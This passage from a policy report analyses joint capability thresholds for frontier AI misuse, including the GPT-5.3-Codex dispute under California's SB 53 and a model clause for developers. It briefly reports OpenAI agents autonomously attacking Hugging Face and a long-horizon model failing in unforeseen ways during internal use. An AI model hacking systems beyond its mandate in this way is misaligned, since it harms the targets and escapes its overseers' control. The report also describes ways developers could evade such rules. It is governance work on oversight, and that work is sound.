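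Each of the four hypothetical models below is part of the way to each of three capability thresholds. The fractions measure that progress on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is the threshold, a fivefold increase in the attackers' chance of success at one stage. A fraction of 0.43 therefore means that the model doubles their chance at that stage.

| Model | Fractions of the three limits | Sum | Effect on the attack's chance of success | All three at least 0.4? | Sum at least 1? |
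|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 1.29 | 8.0 times | Yes | Yes |
| X | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.05 | 5.4 times | No | Yes |
| Y | 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 1.30 | 8.1 times | No | Yes |
| Z | 0.9, 0.05, 0 | 0.95 | 4.6 times | No | No |

If attackers have some chance at every stage without help, as the multipliers require, then W, X and Y are dangerous and Z falls just short. Requiring at least 0.4 in every domain misses X, which is slightly below 0.4 in all of them, and Y, which gives no help in one. The sum classifies all four correctly, but only because the fractions are defined so that a sum of 1 corresponds to a fivefold increase.

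Suppose that the harm is impossible without help in all three domains. Y and Z are then harmless because each gives no help in one domain, however much it helps in the other two. The numbers can't be logarithmic fractions in this case, because any improvement on a zero chance is infinitely large. The same numbers instead represent experts' ratings of how close each model is to each limit. Whether X is dangerous depends on how much help the attackers need, so the table includes two versions of this case.

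| What the harm requires | Dangerous models | Errors of "all three at least 0.4" | Errors of "sum at least 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular help, because stages multiply | W, X, Y | 2 misses (X, Y) | None |
| At least 0.3 in every domain | W, X | 1 miss (X) | 1 false alarm (Y) |
| At least 0.4 in every domain | W | None | 2 false alarms (X, Y) |

The better rule therefore depends on the attackers. The novices at the industrial plant had a 30 percent chance of turning access into damage by themselves, so the sum suits them. If a group has no chance at some stage, the rule should set a minimum for that stage. A developer that doesn't know which case applies could combine the rules, requiring a sum of at least 1 and no fraction below 0.3. This would miss Y in the first case, make no errors in the second and give a false alarm for X in the third. We can't tell from four invented models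 how well the combined rule would work on real ones.

### Where the danger line comes from

The fivefold line needs a justification too. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, explain how a developer could derive such a line. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Capability thresholds measure danger less directly but are much easier to test. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting the risk threshold, modelling the pathways to harm, and then finding the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

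For the plant, expected harm without the model was 6 casualties a year. If society would accept at most another 24 a year from the model, the danger line is (6 + 24)/6, or five times the expected harm without it. With the same allowance, the line would be 41 times the starting figure if that figure were 0.6 casualties a year, and 1.4 times if it were 60. Using one multiplier for every pathway would therefore allow very different amounts of harm. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They add that a threshold covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios are a smaller part of the total risk, so the 24 casualties would have to be one pathway's share of a larger allowance.

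They also describe how regulators replaced three separate risk limits for American rocket launches with a combined one. The old limits were 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and the combined limit was 100 in a million. This is a precedent for judging several dangers together, but a weak one for joint criteria, because any launch that met all three old limits would also meet the new one.

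Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that companies should base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Ideally, regulators would decide how much risk is acceptable, since the harm falls on society. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

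*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiers based on expected harm, with the response to each tier fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues use estimates of expected harm to show why a cyber threshold matters, but they don't want the threshold to depend on them. Their lowest threshold is a rate of complete simulated attacks distinguishable from zero, which marks the point at which models first finished the whole test. They argue that this yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a chosen rate such as 5 percent.

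To guard against flukes, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always meets this requirement, so it has no effect. Requiring the lower end to be above 5 percent would take three successes in ten attempts, but someone would then have to defend the choice of 5 percent. A joint criterion could also set its trigger at the first success, such as the first time a model completes an end-to-end test that crosses domains. This trigger would be easy to defend, but it would come late, after the model had shown that it could do the whole task.

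This work doesn't settle how to set a level for combinations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) observes that individual thresholds don't usually cover compounding abilities, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to account for them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that company frameworks often omit a method for adding up risks or leave it implicit.

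### Weighing misses against false alarms

The danger line is the point at which a model's actual abilities make it dangerous. The trigger can be at a different level, because the developer can only estimate those abilities, and missing a dangerous model has different consequences from raising a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given the evidence. Let F be the cost of acting when the model is harmless, and B the harm that acting prevents when it is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

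p > F/(F + B)

Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, and that halting the release of a harmless one would cost $500 million in lost revenue and lost benefits to users. A halt is then worthwhile if p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 4.8 percent. A closer assessment might cost $2 million and detect four in five dangerous models, preventing an average of $8 billion of harm per dangerous model. If it also wrongly flagged one in twenty harmless models, the needless halts would add an average of $25 million per harmless model. The assessment would still be worthwhile if p were above 0.34 percent, about a fourteenth of the level for a halt.

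These probabilities correspond to levels of the sum. If errors in the estimated sum follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the developer considered all values equally likely beforehand, a model with an estimated sum of 0.67 has a 4.8 percent chance of having a true sum of 1 or above. For a model at 0.46, the chance is 0.34 percent. The developer would assess models from 0.46 upwards. In theory it could halt the release at 0.67, but it would do better to pay for the assessment first and base the decision on the result. If dangerous models are rare, the probabilities are lower for any given estimate, so both levels should be higher.

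Both triggers are below 1 because a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. Koessler and colleagues call the gap between the trigger and 1 a margin of safety, and think it should be larger when the harm is worse or harder to reverse. A Dutch nuclear rule is stricter than proportional, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. For models whose weights the developer will publish, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert.

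Raman and colleagues want developers to investigate small gains in ability but not to treat every detectable gain as intolerable, because that would penalize developers who measure carefully. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) similarly recommends using the industry's main biological threshold to inform decisions about further assessments or safeguards. But a mild consequence justifies a low trigger only if it can lead to a stronger consequence. If nobody can delay a release because of the assessment, B is zero and the assessment is a waste of money at any trigger level.

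### Whether a joint criterion is necessary

Outcome-based thresholds count everything a model contributes only if the developer's tests cover the whole pathway. If they do, the developer doesn't need a separate joint criterion for that pathway, and the test results would be better evidence than any sum of fractions.

If the model could become better at deceiving people, and at nothing else, without changing any evaluation result, then the threshold includes deception but the tests don't measure it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also includes the question of whether a model could "uniquely enable" a scenario in assessments of this kind. Assessors have to be careful with that question. The novices at the plant already had a 0.6 percent chance of success, so the model doesn't uniquely enable their attack, even though it makes the attack eight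 times as likely to succeed.

Lowering the existing thresholds would be simpler than adding a new rule, and nobody would have to identify the dangerous combinations in advance. If an attack has three stages and the fractions add up to at least 1, at least one fraction must be a third or more. Lowering every threshold to a third of its present level would therefore catch every dangerous three-stage combination.

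Lower thresholds would produce many false alarms. A model that reached a third of one limit and gave no other help would make the attack only 1.7 times as likely to succeed, but the lower threshold would flag it. If the three fractions were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the lower thresholds would flag 78 percent of the harmless models. The share would be smaller in practice if abilities tend to rise together, because few models would then be moderate in just one domain. Lower thresholds make sense as an easy way to decide which models need a joint assessment, but not as a reason to restrict a release.

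The objection about other available models is harder to answer, because restricting one more model achieves little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, published by GovAI, reports that some companies' frameworks let them reduce their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

However, this reasoning leads to risk creep. Suppose each new model makes an attack 1.4 times as likely to succeed as the best model already available does. No single release comes near the fivefold threshold, but after five releases the attack is 5.4 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Koessler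 and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

A developer can deal with this by using different comparisons for different decisions. To decide whether a model meets the joint criterion, it would compare the model with the tools available in a fixed year, as OpenAI does for biology. If the model meets the criterion, the developer could then consider other available models when choosing a response. It might reasonably conclude that a halt would be pointless, but it would have to say so openly, and regulators would learn that the total risk had risen. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible in the long term, so the developer would have to review it. Raman and colleagues would not allow the comparison for published weights, which a company can't recall.

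### Whether it would work in practice

Six domains give 57 combinations of two or more: 15 pairs, 20 groups of three, 15 of four, 6 of five, and all six together. Nobody could write and test a rule for each. But a rule for one pair also applies to every larger group that contains the pair, so it covers 16 of the 57 combinations. Rules for two pairs with no domain in common would together cover 28.

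Most combinations also need no rule, because nobody has described a harm that requires them. Murray and colleagues face the same problem with attack scenarios, so they classify the possible attackers, targets and methods and model only the most relevant combinations. A developer that selects combinations this way may miss a pathway, so it should keep expert review alongside the rule.

A bigger worry is that nearly every capable model might trigger the criterion. This could easily happen, because moderate ability in several domains at once is common. Suppose a developer applies the criterion to 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and it flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 20 percent of the others. It would flag 23 or 24 models, about 19 of them harmless. If each flag led to a $2 million assessment, the unnecessary assessments would cost $38 million, a small price for finding four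 or five dangerous models. Needless halts would cost $9.5 billion, at $500 million each.

If the rule flagged 80 or 90 percent of models, it would no longer help the developer choose which ones to assess. The developer should then drop the trigger and assess combinations in every capable model. This would concede the objection, but it would weaken the case for a threshold more than the case for joint assessment.

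Critics can also fairly object that a sum of 1.05 suggests a precision nobody has. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains. If each model's fractions change by 20 percent in either direction, W and Y stay above 1, but X ranges from 0.84 to 1.26 and Z from 0.76 to 1.14, so the rule can't reliably distinguish X from Z. A developer should report such cases as undecided. Raman and colleagues recommend more testing with a larger sample when the confidence interval includes the threshold.

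Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum found that all its members' biological thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which each developer must interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one threshold in an earlier Anthropic policy included a fairly precise number, and that the policy didn't explain how the company would measure it. Two experts who disagree about whether help is "significant" may never find out why, but if one estimates a 1.3-fold increase at a particular stage and the other a threefold increase, they know what to test. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong.

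A more serious problem is that a developer can skew the numbers in its favor. If a sum of 1 delays a product, everyone involved has a reason to arrive at 0.95. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate different parts of the risk. This suits a joint criterion because an assessor who sees only one stage can't tell what estimate would keep the total below the trigger. Each assessor would still need to know what the attackers had achieved at earlier stages, or multiplying the estimates would give the wrong result.

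### What each side has to show

Anyone who proposes a joint criterion should first describe a credible pathway, including who the attackers are and what they can already do. Every ability they list should also pass the removal test.

The proposer also needs evidence that the abilities reinforce each other, but it would be unreasonable to insist on measuring this with human participants. Without help, the novices had a 2 percent chance of deceiving an employee and then getting into the plant's systems. Help with either task raised this to 4 percent, and help with both raised it to 8 percent, compared with the 6 percent expected from adding the two separate gains. A trial with four groups would need about 3,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The virology trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants in total. Automated simulations could supply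 more attempts. Otherwise, the proposer will have to rely on an explicit argument from the structure of the attack.

An estimate of false alarms is the easiest requirement to overlook. The proposer can apply the rule to existing models and count how many it flags, but can't assume the flagged models were harmless just because no disaster followed. If attackers make ten attempts a year with a model's help, each with a 4.8 percent chance of success, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 61 percent. Without the model, it is 94 percent, so a quiet year is only weak evidence that the model is safe. End-to-end tests on a sample of flagged and unflagged models would be more informative.

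The amount of this evidence required should depend on the action it would trigger. A credible pathway, a removal test and a reasoned argument for the interaction should be enough to justify a closer assessment. A proposal to halt releases should cite measurements, including some from an end-to-end test.

A developer may decline to adopt the criterion, but it should give a reason that addresses the pathway. It could name a required ability that the model lacks and attackers can't get elsewhere, an existing evaluation that already covers the combination, or a safeguard that reliably blocks a necessary stage. It could also argue that false alarms would be too burdensome, provided it publishes its estimate of that burden. It isn't enough to reply that the model crossed no threshold, since the proposer is arguing that the existing thresholds don't cover this pathway.

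Asking this of the developer is fair because outsiders can't run most of the tests. The developer has the unrestricted model and the data on how people use it. Raman and colleagues would go further and require developers to make a safety case before release. Ziosi and colleagues caution that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. The narrower duty to respond to a specific pathway avoids much of this problem, because the developer doesn't have to prove that no dangerous combination exists.

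For loss of control, Stix and colleagues offer developers another option, limiting the system's tools, permissions and deployment instead of waiting for agreement on thresholds. This could work well when the danger comes from the model acting by itself. It works less well for the plant, where the attackers provide the access and need only advice and a few convincing messages from the model.

Whatever reason the developer gives for refusing, it should also state what would change its mind, such as a model completing a stage that the developer had considered out of reach. It should reconsider when it releases a more capable model or when new outside tools become available.

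## Wording the criterion so that it can be applied

A developer and its critics can agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether a rule applies to it. This happened with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, in a dispute over the phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the model on 5 February and treated it as the company's first with High cyber capability. In the framework's main table, the safeguards column for that level requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The table mentions long-range autonomy only in the column where OpenAI explains the risk.

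The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the High rating alone created the duty, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the duty arises only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company had already given this reading in a note in the model's system card, where it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

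OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule. Most of the risk column for High cyber concerns people who use a model to attack others, and misalignment safeguards do little about that. They would address only the listed risk that involves autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had also noted in April 2025 that it was unclear whether the duty also depended on autonomy, so OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity to excuse the release.

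The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The column that creates the duty contains no second condition. An appendix lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, and one of them is that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI can therefore cite a lack of autonomy to fulfil the duty, which would be odd if the same lack meant that the duty never arose. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

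The two readings also require different evidence. To use the claim in the appendix, OpenAI would have needed autonomy tests showing that the model couldn't act alone. It had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench and on its own experts' judgement. The other evidence was mixed. The model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but OpenAI wrote that its own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours.

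OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the Midas Project was right about the wording, OpenAI needed more than this monitoring.

### What SB 53 makes binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made this a possible legal violation. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the minimum as adopting a plan of your choice, being honest about it and changing it when necessary. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

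A company can have more than one framework, so it matters which one the law covers. In February, the Midas Project treated OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as binding. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law. OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but the disputed sentence appears only in that older document. Anyone who made the same complaint about a newer model would first have to show that the sentence is legally binding. A developer that adopts a joint criterion should therefore include it in the document it designates under the law, either in full or by reference.

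The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, so the same question could arise there.

### What happened afterwards

Nobody has publicly settled who was right. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

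The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. This is a strong argument about the later models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

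In August, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It was also preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The November system card for GPT-6.2 still listed the categories of version 2.

Later system cards led to a second complaint. Forlini reported in September that the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained none of the risk tiers described in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and no section on loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and that it had assessed the models under the *Preparedness Framework*. The wording again gives some support to both sides. OpenAI promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to document its results in a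 separate model report as well as in system cards or other reporting. But the older *Preparedness Framework* has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it can't fully replace one under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A court has yet to test these allegations.

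Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it.

### What the drafter has to decide

Adding a second condition to a rule can narrow or widen it. If 20 of a developer's models have High cyber capability and 8 of those are also autonomous, a duty that applies to High cyber models covers 20, and adding "and autonomous" cuts this to 8. A joint misuse criterion should instead widen the rule by adding models that are below every existing threshold. The drafter should therefore make it an alternative to the existing thresholds and state that it doesn't limit them. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a single dangerous capability no longer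 counts without a second one. Every condition should also be in the sentence that creates the duty, rather than in a nearby explanation.

The drafter also has to decide what to assume about a capability that nobody has measured well. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI made opposite assumptions about the two conditions. It treated the model as High in cyber because it couldn't rule that level out. It couldn't firmly rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated that condition as unmet because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI made the cautious assumption again in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

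If a rule treats unmeasured abilities as absent, a developer can avoid the rule by not testing. Treating them as present gives the developer a reason to test, but could block a harmless model indefinitely if no good test exists. A reasonable compromise is to let an unmeasured ability trigger a closer assessment but not, by itself, a permanent halt. With the invented costs in the previous section, an assessment was worthwhile once the chance that the model was dangerous reached 0.34 percent, and a halt once it reached 4.8 percent.

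Substitute tests also need a rule. Failing a substitute test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if any model with the ability would pass, so before a developer sees the result, it should explain why any such model would pass.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model meets the criterion, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This arrangement is normal for a company, but it means that the people who want to release a model may also interpret the rule that could delay it. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed sentence in the same system card that announced the model. A clause should name a reviewer with some independence and specify how to resolve ambiguities.

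The results also depend on which version of the model the developer tests. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Outside testers often get something slightly different. Irregular tested a "near-final" version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the people who tested its safeguards worked with earlier models. For a joint criterion, the developer should use the same version for every test, because a good cyber result from one version and a poor deception result from another don't describe any model that people can use.

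For risks from internal use, the relevant version of a model may never be released to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. The tests before deployment had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

Finally, the clause has to specify what the developer must do and by when. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the commentary on version 2 criticizes this wording for not indicating how much assurance is enough. Even "large-scale internal deployment" is imprecise, since the framework gives no number of users or tasks.

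### A model clause

The clause below was drafted for this report and covers misuse. It assumes that the developer keeps a public schedule of harm pathways, described in abstract stages. For each pathway, the schedule lists the attackers, what they can already do, a reference year, and R, the increase in the attackers' chance of success that the developer considers dangerous.

> A model meets this criterion if it makes the attackers in any scheduled pathway at least R times as likely to succeed as they were with the tools available in the reference year. The criterion applies whether or not the model has reached a capability threshold in any domain, and it does not limit any duty that follows from reaching one. The developer measures every stage on the most capable version it plans to release, with the tools that users will have and without safety refusals. If the developer has no valid measurement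 for a stage, the model provisionally meets the criterion, unless the developer shows that help at that stage could not bring the total to R. Before releasing a model that meets the criterion, even provisionally, the developer assesses the whole pathway, including any unmeasured stage. It releases the model only if the assessment shows that the increase, with safeguards in place, is below R. A reviewer outside the product team decides whether the model meets the criterion and whether the assessment is adequate, and publishes the reasons before release. If the clause has two reasonable readings, the reviewer applies the more protective one.

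The table applies the clause to the attack on the industrial plant, with R set at 5. As before, novices without the model have a 0.10 chance of deceiving an employee, a 0.20 chance of then getting into the systems and a 0.30 chance of turning that access into damage. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Deception | Getting in | Causing damage | Whole attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
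| Clear trigger | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 8 times | Meets the criterion |
| Clear pass | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.7 times | Does not meet it |
| Deception unmeasured | Unknown, at most 10 times | 2 times | 2 times | At least 4 times if deception adds nothing, at most 40 | Provisionally meets it |

In the third case, the developer has to measure before release how much the model helps with deception. If the developer assumed no help, it would calculate a fourfold increase and release the model, but improving the novices' chance of deceiving an employee by only a quarter would bring the total to the fivefold line. If the measured increase is 1.1-fold, the total is 4.4 and the developer may release the model. If it is 1.5-fold, the total is 6 and the developer needs safeguards. Where no good test exists, the reviewer could accept expert estimates with a published range, as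 long as the top of the range keeps the total below 5.

A missing measurement doesn't always matter. Suppose the model multiplies the novices' chances by 1.2 at each of the first two stages and nobody has measured the third. No model can multiply a 0.30 chance by more than about 3.3, so the combined multiplier can't exceed 4.8, and the model passes without another test.

For a pathway with alternative routes, the developer would calculate the total from the fault tree.

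### Reviewing the clause

OpenAI commits to reviewing both of its frameworks at least once a year. That is a sensible minimum for a joint criterion, but two kinds of events should prompt an earlier review. One is a test becoming saturated, in which case the developer should treat that stage as unmeasured until it has a better test. The other is an incident that the tests failed to predict, like the failures of OpenAI's long-running model.

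Deciding how to count new outside tools is harder. Suppose free software appears that raises the novices' chance of deceiving an employee from 0.10 to 0.40, and a model doubles their chance at each of the other two stages. The novices now succeed 9.6 percent of the time, 16 times as often as in the reference year, but the model accounts for only a fourfold increase. Paragraph 1 of the draft doesn't specify which figure to use. Under paragraph 6, the reviewer would use the 16-fold figure, which better reflects the danger to the public but holds the developer responsible for somebody else's software. The schedule should specify in advance which figure applies. One option is to use the larger figure to decide whether to assess the model, and to publish both.

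The developer also needs a rule for changing the criterion. OpenAI publishes material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days of making them. A developer with that timetable could loosen a criterion, release a model and explain the change afterwards. To prevent this, the version in force when testing begins should apply to the model throughout. When the developer replaces a test, it should also run both the old and new versions on at least one model, so that outsiders can tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the test.

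### Obeying the letter and missing the purpose

A developer could comply with every paragraph of the draft and still release a dangerous model, most easily by limiting what the schedule lists. If the schedule lists only pathways that stay within one domain, the criterion will never detect a dangerous combination. If it lists only professional attackers, most models will seem to add little to what they can already do. Outsiders should therefore be able to propose a pathway and get a written answer, and the reviewer should be able to add pathways to the schedule.

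A developer could also get around the clause through the timing of its tests. It could test a model with few tools, release it, and add better tools a month later. Or it could divide an improvement into several small updates and treat each as too minor to assess, which would be risk creep within a single product. The developer should repeat the calculation when it adds important tools, and always measure the total increase since the reference year, not since the last update.

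Estimates can also cluster just below the limit. One total of 4.9 may be an honest estimate, but several in a row would suggest that somebody is adjusting the estimates to stay under the limit. Publishing the estimate for each stage, with its range, would make this easier to notice. The reviewer should also be able to order an end-to-end test when a total is close to R.

SB 53 does little to prevent any of this, because it holds developers to their promises without requiring them to promise a joint criterion. It may even discourage precise clauses, since a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a numerical rule than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. A company can also remove an inconvenient joint criterion, as long as it publishes the change. Lawmakers could address this by requiring every framework to explain how the developer assesses combinations of capabilities,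 while leaving the choice of method to the developer. A company could still choose a weak method, but it would have to describe it publicly and follow it.
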